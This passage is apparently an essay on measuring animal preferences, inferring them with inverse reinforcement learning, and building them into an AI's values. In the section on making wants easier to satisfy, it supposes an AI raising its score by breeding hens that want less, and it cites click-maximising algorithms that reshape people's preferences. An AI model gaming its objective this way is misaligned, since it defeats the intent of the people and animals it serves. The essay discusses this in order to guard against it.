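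In other cases, an animal passes both parts of the test even though getting what it wants does not serve it. An animal might work for a reward that does it no harm but gives it no pleasure. An animal in a dull cage might stay healthy and want very little, because it has never known anything better or has stopped seeking it. The altered sow is the extreme case. If scientists also gave her bones and muscles that stayed strong without exercise, she would be healthy and have what she wanted. Nothing would be wrong by Dawkins's definition, or by Duncan's as long as she felt content. Anyone who still thinks she has a poor life would have to judge it by something else, such as the pleasures an ordinary pig can have and she can't.

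## How a machine could infer animal preferences from behaviour

In a choice or demand test, the experimenter decides beforehand which options to compare. A machine could instead infer what an animal seems to want from a recording of its behaviour over hours or days. The main method for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. When the behaviour is an animal's, that function serves as a model of what the animal wants.

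### From a path to a reward

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, set out what the method requires. For a mouse in a maze, the researcher lists the places the mouse can be, the moves it can make from each and where each move leads. The researcher also has to assume something about how the mouse decides. The usual assumption is that it takes better moves more often, but not always:

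P(move a) = e^Q(a) / (e^Q(a) + e^Q(b) + …)

The sum at the bottom covers every available move. Q(a) is the total value of move a, which is the reward the mouse gets now plus the reward it can expect later. Later rewards count for less. If each step of delay takes 3 per cent off a reward's value, a reward 23 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

A computer starts with a guess at the rewards, calculates Q for every move, and uses the formula to work out how probable the mouse's actual moves would be. It then adjusts the rewards to make those moves more probable, and repeats the process until the fit stops improving.

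If the mouse turns left at a fork 73 per cent of the time, the formula puts the value of left 1 unit above the value of right, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73. The two values could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, as Ashwood and colleagues note. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with e^Q as an option's worth. A choice test is therefore the one-step case of inverse reinforcement learning, and neither can show whether any of the options is good. Multi-step inverse reinforcement learning can also handle sequences of choices. When a thirsty mouse passes many junctions on its way to water, the method can assign the reward to the water rather than the junctions.

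### Mice in mazes and worms on a plate

The newest work, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026), covers mice catching crickets and mice learning a labyrinth with cues. The hunting mice switched between a few objectives during each trial, and the labyrinth mice's rewards changed as they learned. In both cases, the models predicted actions that the researchers had not used to fit them.

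In 2021, Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published a set of recordings that several other teams have since used. Ten thirsty mice spent seven hours in the dark in a maze with 127 junctions and end points. Water was available at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. A single reward function describes such a mouse badly, because once it has drunk it wants something else. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, therefore used a model that can switch between several. They fitted it to 80 per cent of the recordings, without giving it the water's location, and found three reward functions: one for reaching water, one for going home to the entrance and one for exploring. Under the exploring function, a mouse already at the water gained more by leaving than by staying, which makes sense when the next drink is up to 90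 seconds away.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) found the same three goals using a small neural network that keeps track of what the mouse has done so far. The network predicted the held-back moves somewhat better, scoring −0.65 against the earlier model's −0.73. If these scores are natural logarithms averaged over moves, as they appear to be, the network typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the earlier model and 25 per cent for a random guess among four moves.

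With six goals instead of three, the same figure rises to about 59 per cent. Sheng and colleagues kept three because that number fit the known events in the maze, and because extra goals tend to split an animal's path into segments nobody can name. This is a sensible way to get a readable result, but it makes the number of wants in the model partly the researchers' choice.

Good prediction is also weak evidence that a model has inferred the right rewards. Ke and colleagues tested several versions of their model on a simulated animal whose rewards they had set themselves. All the versions predicted its moves better than a standard model with one reward function, but only the fullest version recovered the true rewards accurately. Simulations like this are a stricter test because the true rewards are known. Sheng and colleagues' method passed such a test, using a simulated animal that became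 more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, recovered the rewards behind nine simulated tasks. But real mice may not make decisions by the rules programmed into simulated animals.

Another check is to compare animals that should want different things. Ashwood and colleagues had recordings of ten more mice that were not thirsty and had no water in the maze. For the thirsty mice, the model assigned a high reward to the water point at the start of a trip, but a higher one to home after about six seconds. For the other mice, it assigned the same spot no more reward than the average place, and it assigned a reward to leaving home and exploring.

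Some researchers have compared inferred rewards with dopamine. Ke and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 in two of their model's five modes, using recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 on similar data, so the inferred rewards account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine. These correlations are modest, and since dopamine seems to have more to do with wanting than with liking, even a perfect correlation would not show that the mice enjoyed what they pursued.

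The method also works on much simpler animals. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) kept the roundworm *C. elegans* at 20 °C, with or without food, then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. They described each worm's situation by the temperature and how fast it was changing, and left out its position because a worm can't tell where it is on the plate. They also modelled how a worm would move if it kept going as it was, so that the rewards accounted only for departures from that movement.

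Fed worms favoured a steady 20 °C, and starved worms avoided it. Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the result for fed worms in four ways. Temperature and its rate of change together predicted movement better than temperature alone. Simulated worms with the inferred values gathered near 20 °C, as real ones do. The same pattern appeared in a second strain of worm but not in random wandering.

None of this shows that a worm feels anything about 20 °C. Sheng and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of a robot arm. It identified phases of approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, even though the goals belonged to the people controlling the arm.

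### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle the reward

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the founding papers, describes the full set of reward functions that would make a given behaviour the best possible. The set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every behaviour is equally good for an animal that wants nothing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason.

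Changing an animal's surroundings removes some of the ambiguity about what it wants. If a mouse always ends up in one corner, it may want the corner or the food there, and a researcher can find out which by moving the food. Researchers can also test an inferred reward by checking its predictions. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* gives a toy example in which the reward inferred from one path through a maze predicts the new path after the walls move.

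Some changes to the environment are more informative than others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program chose which of 100 simulated mazes to watch an agent in. It learned as much from 20 paths in the mazes it chose as from 100 paths when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which the agent could reach none of its goals. If an agent wanders evenly in such a maze, it evidently values all the remaining places alike. An experimenter could similarly remove a hen's favourite resources and see whether she still distinguishes between the rest.

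In those simulations the program knew how the agent made decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where it doesn't. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. A hen that stays in her cage may like the cage and choose what she likes, hate the cage and reliably choose what she hates, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule.

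All three accounts can match everything the hen would do in any surroundings, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simple explanations doesn't help either. The account in which she chooses what she hates is about as simple as the ordinary one, because it only has to reverse both the reward and the planner. The account in which she wants nothing is simpler than either. Inferring what she wants therefore requires an assumption that doesn't come from the recordings.

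Biology gives us good reason to assume that animals don't consistently choose the opposite of what they want. Hens that did so would have avoided food when hungry, and natural selection would have removed them. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a similar argument would work for people, because human goals differ from what evolution selects for. Even for hens, the argument doesn't rule out the particular mistakes they make in captivity.

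### A hen at an open door

Suppose a camera records a hen from a battery cage standing at an open door to an outdoor run, and she stays in. She may prefer the cage, not know what the run is like, or be afraid of anything new.

Suppose a hen values the run 1 unit more than the cage once she is used to it, but its strangeness at first lowers its value to her by 3 units. The run is then worth 2 units less to her than the cage, and the formula gives her a 12 per cent chance of going out. A hen that knows both places and prefers the cage by 2 units also goes out 12 per cent of the time, so their recordings look the same. After some time in the run, the first hen's fear wears off and she goes out 73 per cent of the time, while the second stays at 12. Some of Dawkins's hens changed as the first hen does.

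That change doesn't show whether the hen had been ignorant or afraid, because time in the run reduces both. A slow change doesn't settle the question either, since fear may fade slowly and a large, complicated place may take a long time to learn. A better test is to put a harmless new object beside her feeder. She should hesitate to eat if she fears novelty, but not if she just doesn't know what is outside.

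Adding weight to the door shows how much effort a hen will make to get through it. If she pushes through to the run half the time at 400 grams, the run's advantage over the cage is just enough to offset the effort of pushing 400 grams. If she pushes through to food half the time at 1,200 grams after three hours without it, the food has three times that advantage, provided each extra gram deters her equally. A machine couldn't infer this ratio from recordings of an open door. But a hen that is still afraid of the run won't push hard for it, so the weights are informative only after she has got used to it.

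Even then, the formula assumes that when the hen chooses the cage, as she does 27 per cent of the time, the choice is noise. This suggests that she would lose nothing if someone shut the cage for good. But she may like a change, or like to check on the cage. An experimenter could look for a pattern, such as visits to the cage after long spells outside, and change the model if a pattern appears.

How far ahead a hen looks is harder to infer. A hen that keeps returning to a trap-nest may not mind being shut in, which fits a model with a long planning horizon. She may also mind it very much but give little weight to what happens later, which fits a model with a short horizon. Sheng and colleagues used a fixed discount of 3 per cent a step for their mice. Ashwood and colleagues chose the discount rate that best predicted behaviour, but this method can't distinguish between explanations that predict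 the same behaviour.

The standard formula also doesn't allow for the starlings that preferred a food source because they had been hungry when they found it. It would assign two different rewards to identical food. *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology* (2024) treats such departures more explicitly, by inferring rewards from lever presses while measuring how far the animal strays from the best behaviour, but the experimenter has to specify what the best behaviour would be.

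The list of situations is also an assumption. A model can assign reward only to things the researcher recorded, so one that uses only the hen's position could attribute the value of the sunlight or the other hens in the run to the run itself.

### What automation adds

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a lot of behavioural data. Ashwood and colleagues say their method needs more than a hundred paths. Automated cages can supply far more. In the group cage where Kahnau and colleagues tested drinks, each mouse entered the test area about 11 times a day, mostly at night. The longest test ran for 64 days with 12 mice, which comes to roughly 8,000 visits, each recorded for a particular mouse and made without handling. Weekly cage cleaning still disturbed the mice, and two days of data were lost because of a faulty gate.

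More data doesn't prevent misreadings. These mice spent more time in the test area when it offered only plain water than when it also offered almond milk. They had to take turns, and only seven were left to share the area by the plain-water test, compared with 11 in the milk test. They may also have gone in partly to explore. A program that took time as a sign of liking might still conclude that the milk put them off.

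On farms, cameras and sensors could record an animal's choices throughout its life. Dawkins's *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* (2021) points out that this would show how wants change over the day and with age, which an observer taking notes by hand can rarely track. Meat chickens, for example, spend more time on platforms than on bar perches, especially as they get heavier and find it harder to balance.

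Many farm systems measure health or output rather than what animals want. Cameras, leg sensors, pressure pads and the sound of footsteps can all reveal a lame cow. Microphones pick up coughing in pigs, and cameras can warn of tail-biting by detecting changes in how pigs carry their tails. A cow can pass all these checks and still badly want to be out on pasture. Milk yield and growth are even worse measures of what she wants, because breeding and feed can raise both without giving her anything she would choose. Dawkins regards health as the easier half of her definition for a computer to recognise.

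The other half is harder because many bodily signs are ambiguous. A cow's eyes cool when a farmer confines her to trim her feet, and also when she gets especially tasty food. Dawkins proposes first using choice and demand tests to establish what the animals want, then recording them with and without it, and keeping only the signs that differ reliably. Chicks' calls pass this test, since chicks give loud, high calls when they are cold, hungry or alone and soft twitters when they have what they want. Pigs' grunts overlap too much for people to use, though Dawkins expects that machine learning may separate them. A model trained on such recordings of chicks can estimate whether they have what they want, but it can't discover a want that nobody has tested.

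This order of work makes sense, but it limits what the sensors can do. Any mistake in the original tests carries over into the software, which then repeats it in every barn. In most chicken houses the software can't tell birds apart, so it works on the whole flock, and an average could hide a minority of birds that want something different.

Computers can also give animals control. Some cows already choose when to be milked by a machine. Each choice adds to the record, though a cow may visit the machine to relieve a full udder or to get any feed it provides.

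Farmers buy equipment that pays for itself, which favours sensors for disease and growth. Dawkins hopes that animals that have what they want will also have stronger immune systems, which would make it profitable to give them what they want, but she says this still needs testing. In *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Dawkins (2025) argues that the technology can fulfil its promise only if automated measures capture what people mean by good welfare, and if both the public and the industry are satisfied that they do. Oxford's page on this research, *Smart farming & artificial intelligence*, reports a recent grant from McDonald's and the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research, so the industry already has a stake in the results.

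### Wild animals

Inference from recorded movement matters most for wild animals, because researchers can rarely offer them a controlled choice. Ke and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Hirakawa's team inferred rewards from the tracks of shearwaters, a kind of seabird. The team identified features of the environment that the birds favoured and found that males and females preferred different migration routes. Another team used pigeons' movements to infer the rewards behind flocking and identify the leaders.

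With enough tracking data, a machine could estimate which habitats a species seeks out, how long a detour it will make to avoid a road or a predator, and how both change with the season. The length of a detour is like the amount of work an animal must do for a reward in a demand study, except that no experimenter sets it. The researcher also has to separate where a bird steers from where the wind carries it, much as Yamaguchi and colleagues separated a worm's turns from its momentum.

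But in nature nobody has arranged the options, and they come in bundles. A shearwater that follows a coast may be after fish, an easy wind or a landmark. Storms, droughts and new fences sometimes separate these, and a track that spans such a change is more informative than many that don't. Researchers can rarely show a wild animal an alternative it doesn't know. A bird that returns to a poor feeding ground every year may never have found a better one nearby, and its track looks just like that of a bird that has visited both and prefers the first. Thorpe's buffalo were an unusually good case in this respect, because they knew both the pens and the park.

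## Putting measured preferences into an AI's value target

If an AI's makers have good records of what hens choose and how hard the hens work for it, they could build the AI to act on the preferences as measured, on corrected preferences or on extrapolated ones. Dawkins's tests of hens with a battery cage and an outdoor run show how much these can differ.

### One hen, three inputs

An AI that used a cage-reared hen's first choice without correction might keep her in the cage. If it used her corrected preference, measured after a few minutes in the run, it would let her out. To use her extrapolated preference, it would have to model what she would choose if she understood the death rates of free-range flocks, and nobody knows what that would be.

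Careful experimenters let animals get to know the options before testing them, which already helps keep the AI from caging the hen by mistake. Many published preferences have therefore been corrected, at least for inexperience. The danger is greater with data that machines collect automatically, because a camera in a barn can record thousands of choices by birds that have never experienced the alternatives.

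Some corrections work only for groups. If an experimenter balances out starlings' bias towards food they first found when hungry, the corrected preference is an average across the group and may not match any single bird's preference. It is also not always clear what counts as a defect in the test. Rats drink less morphine in a colony than alone, and moving an isolated rat into a colony could count as correcting its preference or as giving it a new one.

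Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* summarises an existing proposal to extract animals' values and combine them for an AI. One option in the proposal is to use the preferences animals reveal through their behaviour.

### Extrapolating a hen

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) proposed more ambitiously that a superintelligent AI should do what all sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind, give the model more knowledge and time to think, and act on the wants that the improved models shared, without altering any real animal. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because risking harm to such a being is worse than not risking it.

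The main objection is that a dog or a worm has no wish about how its wishes should be extrapolated. In Yudkowsky's original definition, a person's volition includes only the desires that the person would want it to include. Fred's volition excludes his hatred of Steve because he disowns that hatred. The other parts of the definition also fit a hen less well than they fit Fred.

| Part of the definition | What a person can do | What a hen can do |
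|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | learn which box holds the diamond | learn what the run is like, but not its death rate |
| "thought faster" | find a simpler plan after a week's thought | solve some problems with practice, but not think through a plan for her life |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | disown a hatred | nothing comparable, as far as anyone knows |
| "had grown up farther together" | change views by talking to others | learn from flockmates, but not argue with them |
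| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | say which desires should count | nothing comparable, as far as anyone knows |

Moret replies that people can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. In both cases, the improvements to the model supply the abilities that the real being lacks. This answers the worry that hens aren't clever enough. A harder problem is that, according to Yudkowsky, extrapolation has to start from a person's present judgement of what would be wiser or better and build on it step by step, and a hen has no such judgement. Engineers could make a model of her cleverer in many ways, each of which might lead to different wants, and nothing about the hen would favour one way over another. The engineers would have to choose, and the result could reflect their choice more than it reflects the hen.

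How much this matters depends on the animal. If a roundworm's goals hardly change with anything it learns, extrapolating them would be harmless but pointless, because the result would be roughly the same goals. The difficulty is greatest for animals such as pigs and hens, which learn a lot but can't tell us what they would think of an argument.

Moret concedes that a squirrel's extrapolated preferences might be weird and that we have no idea what they would be. Moret would include squirrels anyway, mainly to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, since the desire to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have. This is a good reason to give direct weight to what squirrels want, but a weaker reason to extrapolate their wants, because a squirrel already tries to get away from things that hurt it.

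### Where to stop

The best argument for stopping at corrected preferences is that people can check them. If an AI predicts that hens familiar with the run will push a 400-gram door to reach it, anyone with hens and such a door can test this. No experiment can show what a hen would want if she understood mortality statistics, so an AI's makers could put their own views into her extrapolated preference, even by accident, without anyone noticing.

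Yudkowsky gives a related warning about people. He thinks we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept, because we do it badly and are strongly inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He makes an exception for parents and children, and animal keepers are often in a position more like a parent's than a friend's. He also thinks that a very powerful AI needs different precautions, and that granting a dangerous wish merely because the person insisted on it would not be kind.

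The objection to stopping there is that some animals make choices that harm them. Fish don't avoid lethal levels of selenium, and ordinary experience won't make vaccination attractive to a cow. But an AI can know that selenium is bad for fish without imagining what a fully informed fish would want. It could use health as a second input alongside corrected preferences, as Dawkins's definition of welfare does.

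Corrected preferences and health can still conflict. If hens prefer the run but die more often there, someone has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. Under extrapolation, the engineers who designed the cleverer hen would influence that decision, even though it appears to be the hen's own. Choosing a weight for health is also a human judgement, but other people can see and dispute it, so corrected preferences plus health are the better starting point.

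Extrapolation could still have a limited use as a warning. Yudkowsky proposes that an extrapolation's power to recommend an action should shrink as the extrapolation moves further from a person's actual decision, but that its power to veto an action should shrink much more slowly. For the hen in the trap-nest, an AI could refuse to shut the door because it predicts that she will want to get out after laying. It can check this prediction by watching whether she pushes at the door.

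Inconsistent choices don't force an AI to extrapolate either. Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, find out which the person enjoys most, let them choose, or consider what they would want after learning that their preferences were circular. Only the last involves extrapolation, and the other three would work for a mouse whose choices between shelters form a cycle.

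Moret gives another argument against relying on present preferences. If an ancient civilisation had built its values into a superintelligence, all later generations would have been stuck with them, and our own values could be just as mistaken. The argument is weaker for hens than for people, because hens' wants don't improve through moral debate. But we keep learning more about what hens want, so an AI should be able to revise its record of their wants.

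One way to allow for this is to keep the AI uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell's principles are about people, but when he described the general idea on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said the party to be helped "could be any entity" that wants a machine to do something good for it.

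Russell cites research showing that a machine of this kind avoids changing things whose value it doesn't know. Even with no knowledge of what people want, it takes actions that give them more options. An AI that applied this to a hen could leave the door between the cage and the run open. It would need a stored preference mainly for decisions that remove options, such as building a barn without a run. The approach is weaker for animals because a hen, unlike a person, can't deliberately teach the machine, complain or switch it off, so people would have to watch for errors on her behalf.

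### Comparing one animal's wants with another's

An AI looking after one animal can rank that animal's wants from the animal's own test results. If the AI looks after two animals and has something only one of them can use, it also has to compare their wants. The animals' effort is a poor guide, because a strong animal can push a heavier door than a weak one, and a hungry animal gives up food less readily than a full one.

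A common solution is to divide the effort each animal makes for a resource by the effort it makes for food. In the second mink experiment, the animals pushed an average of 2,000 grams for the pool and 2,062 for food, which gives the pool a score of 0.97. The cows in the pasture experiment pushed 31.2 kilograms for pasture and 36.9 for fresh feed, which gives pasture a score of 0.85. These scores are not enough to conclude that mink want pools more than cows want pasture, because some of the mink may have reached the limit of their strength, the cows took the feed test at the time of day when they were keenest to eat, and hunger may not feel the same to both species.

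Suppose animals A and B both want the same space. A values it 0.8 times as much as food, and B values it 0.5 times as much. If the AI treats their hunger as equally important, A gets the space. If it counts B's hunger double, B's score rises to 1.0 and B gets it. The result changes when B's hunger counts for more than 1.6 times A's, because 0.8 divided by 0.5 is 1.6. The AI can't learn from the tests how much weight to give each animal's hunger.

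Part of the difference between A and B may come from the experiment. If B had gone without food for longer and was working twice as hard for it as usual, its normal score for the space would be 1.0, and it would beat A without any special weight. With two hens, an experimenter can prevent this by testing both after the same number of hours without food. This doesn't work between species, because some shrews starve within a day while a python can go without food for months.

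Another method is to score each animal's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1. This removes differences in strength, but it assumes that every animal has the same amount at stake. The scores also depend on what the researchers offer. If they had left out food and the pool, the plastic tunnel could have been a mink's best option and scored 1.

Economists and philosophers have long argued about the same problem in people. One response is to avoid comparisons and approve a change only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This doesn't help when A and B want the same space. Russell treats comparisons between people's preferences as an open problem for AI, and refers to Amartya Sen and Robert Nozick, among others.

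Sen argues in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) that rough comparisons are often enough. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even though we can't measure anyone's satisfaction exactly. An AI could compare A and B in the same way. If every reasonable estimate put the importance of B's hunger at between half and one and a half times that of A's, A should get the space, because the whole range lies below 1.6. If reasonable estimates ran up to three times, the AI would have no clear answer. Yudkowsky thinks that a young AI that is too uncertain about what people want should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, and the same policy would make sense here.

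Nozick warned against adding up satisfaction by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that a rule of maximising the total would give it everything. An AI that added up weighted wants could similarly give nearly everything to whichever species its designers had given the highest weight.

Small weights also cause problems when there are enough animals. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whom Moret cites on uncertain sentience, has proposed multiplying the weight a being would have if it were sentient by the probability that it is. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. If an ant had a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, and its wants would then be a thousandth as strong as a person's, ants would still outweigh people by 25 to 1. Demand tests can't supply either the probability of sentience or the relative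 strength of the wants. Anyone who adds up wants across species is therefore relying heavily on guesses, though this doesn't prove that ants should count for nothing.

### Making wants easier to satisfy

An AI can also satisfy more of an animal's preferences by changing those preferences. Russell gives a human example, saying that social media algorithms that try to maximise clicks will learn to influence people so that their clicking becomes more predictable. He therefore wants AI systems to have no incentive to change people's preferences just to make them easier to satisfy.

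The incentive could be strong with farm animals. Suppose an AI's task is to raise the share of hens' wants that a farm meets, which is now 60 per cent. Giving the hens outdoor runs would raise it to 90 per cent and cost 10 units per hen. Replacing them with hens bred to have no interest in going outside would raise it to 100 per cent and cost 1 unit per hen. An AI that aimed only to maximise the percentage would choose the breeding programme.

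Moret discusses a similar danger with digital minds. If the AI tried to satisfy all the beings that would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds with trivial wants and ignore everyone else. Moret proposes that the AI serve only the beings that exist when it decides, and take account of new ones once they exist. On the farm, this rule favours the runs, because today's hens want to go outside and replacing them with indifferent hens would do nothing for them.

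But farmers replace their flocks every year or two anyway. When the AI has to decide which breed to hatch next, no one has measured any living hen's preference about it. Moret proposes a second safeguard for such cases. The extrapolated models would understand how the system worked, foresee what would happen if it filled up with beings whose wants were easy to satisfy, and refuse to allow it. That could work if the models were as wise as Moret hopes. Measured preferences offer no such protection, because a real hen doesn't know that the breeding programme exists. If a powerful AI used only measured preferences, someone else would have to decide which animals it may create.

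Animals that are already alive need protection from manipulation too. If the AI judges its actions by what an animal wanted beforehand, it gains nothing by teaching a hen to fear the run. But it also has no reason to introduce a mink to a pool, because a mink that has never seen a pool doesn't yet want one. If it judges by what the animal wants afterwards, it will offer the pool, but it may also teach the hen to fear the run.

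The way an animal's wants changed matters. The mink learned about something real and could still choose to ignore it, whereas the hen lost the chance to enjoy the run. The AI's designers could have it count changes that come from experience of an option and exclude those that come from fear, drugs, deprivation or breeding. Banning all breeding that changes wants would go too far, because it would rule out a meat chicken with a smaller appetite that could eat its fill and stay healthy. People would have to approve such exceptions. They could also keep a reference flock that the AI had no part in breeding, and compare each new breed with it to see which wants had disappeared.

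### Foxes and hens

In an extreme example from Arbital, extrapolated animals given a direct say might outvote people and choose a world in which they became godlike rulers over other animals that suffered. A more ordinary worry is that predators would want to go on killing.

Moret replies that predators' preferences are very unlikely to lead the AI to cause suffering on an enormous scale, because the preferences of all the victims would count against it. This is persuasive for catastrophes, which would have a great many victims, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do about one fox and one hen. The hen's preference not to be eaten may be stronger than the fox's preference for a meal, but the fox will starve if it never eats.

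Preference tests could help here by showing what the fox wants. If it works as hard for a meal it hasn't caught as for a chance to hunt, the AI could feed it and protect the hen. If it also wants the chase, something artificial to chase might satisfy it. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Russell cites on the preferences of evil people, argued that we should leave wants such as sadism and envy out of the calculation. His argument doesn't apply to the fox, which wants a meal and isn't known to care whether the hen suffers.

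In the wild, the AI would need to understand ecology as well as preferences, because it would also have to consider the later effects of its actions. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so adding up wants could lead the AI to remove the predators. The prey might then multiply until hunger and disease killed them. No choice test on a rabbit would reveal this, because the rabbit chooses only between the options in front of it. Thorpe's buffalo apparently preferred cattle yards to a park that smelled of lions, but we can't infer from that choice how the park would fare without lions.

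### Votes or evidence

Yudkowsky's alternative is to extrapolate only people and rely on their concern for animals. Arbital gives three reasons. We could be wrong to think that mammals matter, and if we are right, extrapolated people will decide to protect them anyway. Extrapolated animals might want things we would regret having allowed. And since some people don't care about animals, it is fairer for those who do to use part of their own influence to protect them.

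Arbital concedes that the first two reasons alone would also justify leaving out everyone who didn't contribute to the AI project. The third reason distinguishes animals from other people who didn't contribute. Animals aren't paying for the project, and they can't withdraw their support or get angry if it ignores them. Including all living people in the base is a simple compromise that could prevent a fight over who controls the AI.

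Moret imagines an AI that extrapolated only the values of men, or only those of the head of the company that built it. Everyone else would be safe only as far as the people included cared about them. Few people would accept this, even though men might become very considerate after enough reflection. Moret thinks animals face a larger risk from an AI that extrapolates only human values, since people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and have already caused immense suffering on farms for the sake of taste.

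Yudkowsky's base also includes small children and isolated tribes that have never heard of AI, although they can't bargain either. Arbital gives four reasons for including them: ignoring them would seem unkind, they will live in the future the AI creates, their relatives might object, and including them keeps the boundary simple. Many animals will live in that future too. Moret is therefore right that bargaining power alone doesn't explain who is in the base. But a simple boundary is still useful if the alternative is each group fighting to add its own candidates.

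How well people would represent animals depends partly on how much strong feelings count. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong wish held by 10 per cent of people could override a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. According to Arbital, most people would probably gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so even a small group that strongly opposed the harm should be able to stop it.

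That seems plausible for battery cages. It is more doubtful for wild animals, because some people feel strongly about keeping nature as it is. A contributor to the online discussion *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* asks how confident we can be that nobody's extrapolated wishes would include preserving natural environments, or living a pastoral life among unmodified animals. These people may not want any animal to suffer, but the nature they want to keep includes starvation, parasites and predators.

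Giving strong feelings extra weight can also backfire. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of bargaining that starts by giving each person an equal chance of becoming dictator, and agreed it was reason enough to reject that starting point. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly wanted to create hell for everyone else, and hell was 100 times as bad as heaven was good. Everyone else might have to hand over the entire future to avoid a 1 per cent chance of hell.

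In his original essay, Yudkowsky also does not promise that humanity would be kind. He considers a case in which 80 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, would let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility, but would not have the programmers forbid it in advance, because he thinks programmers who fixed the outcome would be taking over the world. He would instead let someone inspect the result and decide whether to switch the AI off, so the protection of animals would depend on that person's conscience.

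Russell (2019) also relies on human concern for animals. According to Moret, he argues in *Human Compatible* that people's preferences already include animals' well-being, and that an AI would act on this less short-sightedly than people do. He also thinks it would be hard to justify building a machine that cared more about animals than people do. His point about short-sightedness is somewhat persuasive, because a shopper may dislike cages and still buy the cheapest eggs. But acting less short-sightedly would not help animals that hardly anyone cares about.

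Measured preferences are useful under either approach. If the base includes animals, their preferences work like votes, and if it includes only people, the same preferences are evidence about how to help animals. For example, someone who cared about hens and knew more would know that litter can matter more to them than extra room. Using preferences as evidence also makes mistakes easier to correct, because people can discount a bad experiment. The drawback is that even excellent evidence won't help hens if people don't care about them.

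Moret doesn't claim that we should build the sentientist version. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to detect their suffering. If an error reversed the AI's goal, a better original goal would lead to a worse outcome. If powerful people strongly preferred a human-only system, pushing for the sentientist one could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

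### What current AI models learn about animals

AI ethics has mostly ignored animals. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Singer and Tse (2023) reviewed 72 statements of AI principles and found that only one, from the Serbian government, discussed animals. They found that just 7 of more than 200 papers and books did. The welfare of conscious machines, which were still hypothetical, came up far more often.

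Moret, Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should avoid harming animals when this doesn't involve significant costs, a more modest proposal than Moret's earlier one. According to the abstract of their 2026 reply to critics, listed on PhilPeople, they kept to this "basic" standard for language models for practical reasons and don't regard it as a limit in principle. They now favour different degrees of concern for animals in different applications. Even the basic standard requires some knowledge of what harms an animal, and preference tests could supply part of it.

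In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a small open language model compassion for animals. They had another model write about 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports, from templates. The documents presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making and linked it to good results. According to one template, an AI system naturally comes to feel empathy for other species by learning to be helpful, harmless and honest. None of the documents stated outright that the model ought to care. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the small model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

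They then gave both copies Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), a test of 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and city planning. A separate AI model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on up to 13 criteria, including whether the copy considers the animals' interests, suggests cheap ways to reduce harm and prioritizes severe harms. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 per cent.

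This comparison isn't quite fair, because the first copy learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. Its advantage also didn't last through further training. After 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, it scored 47.9 per cent against 41.7. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2 and 51.7, and the difference was no longer significant. Developers normally give a model a lot of further training, so they would need a way to preserve what it had learned about animals.

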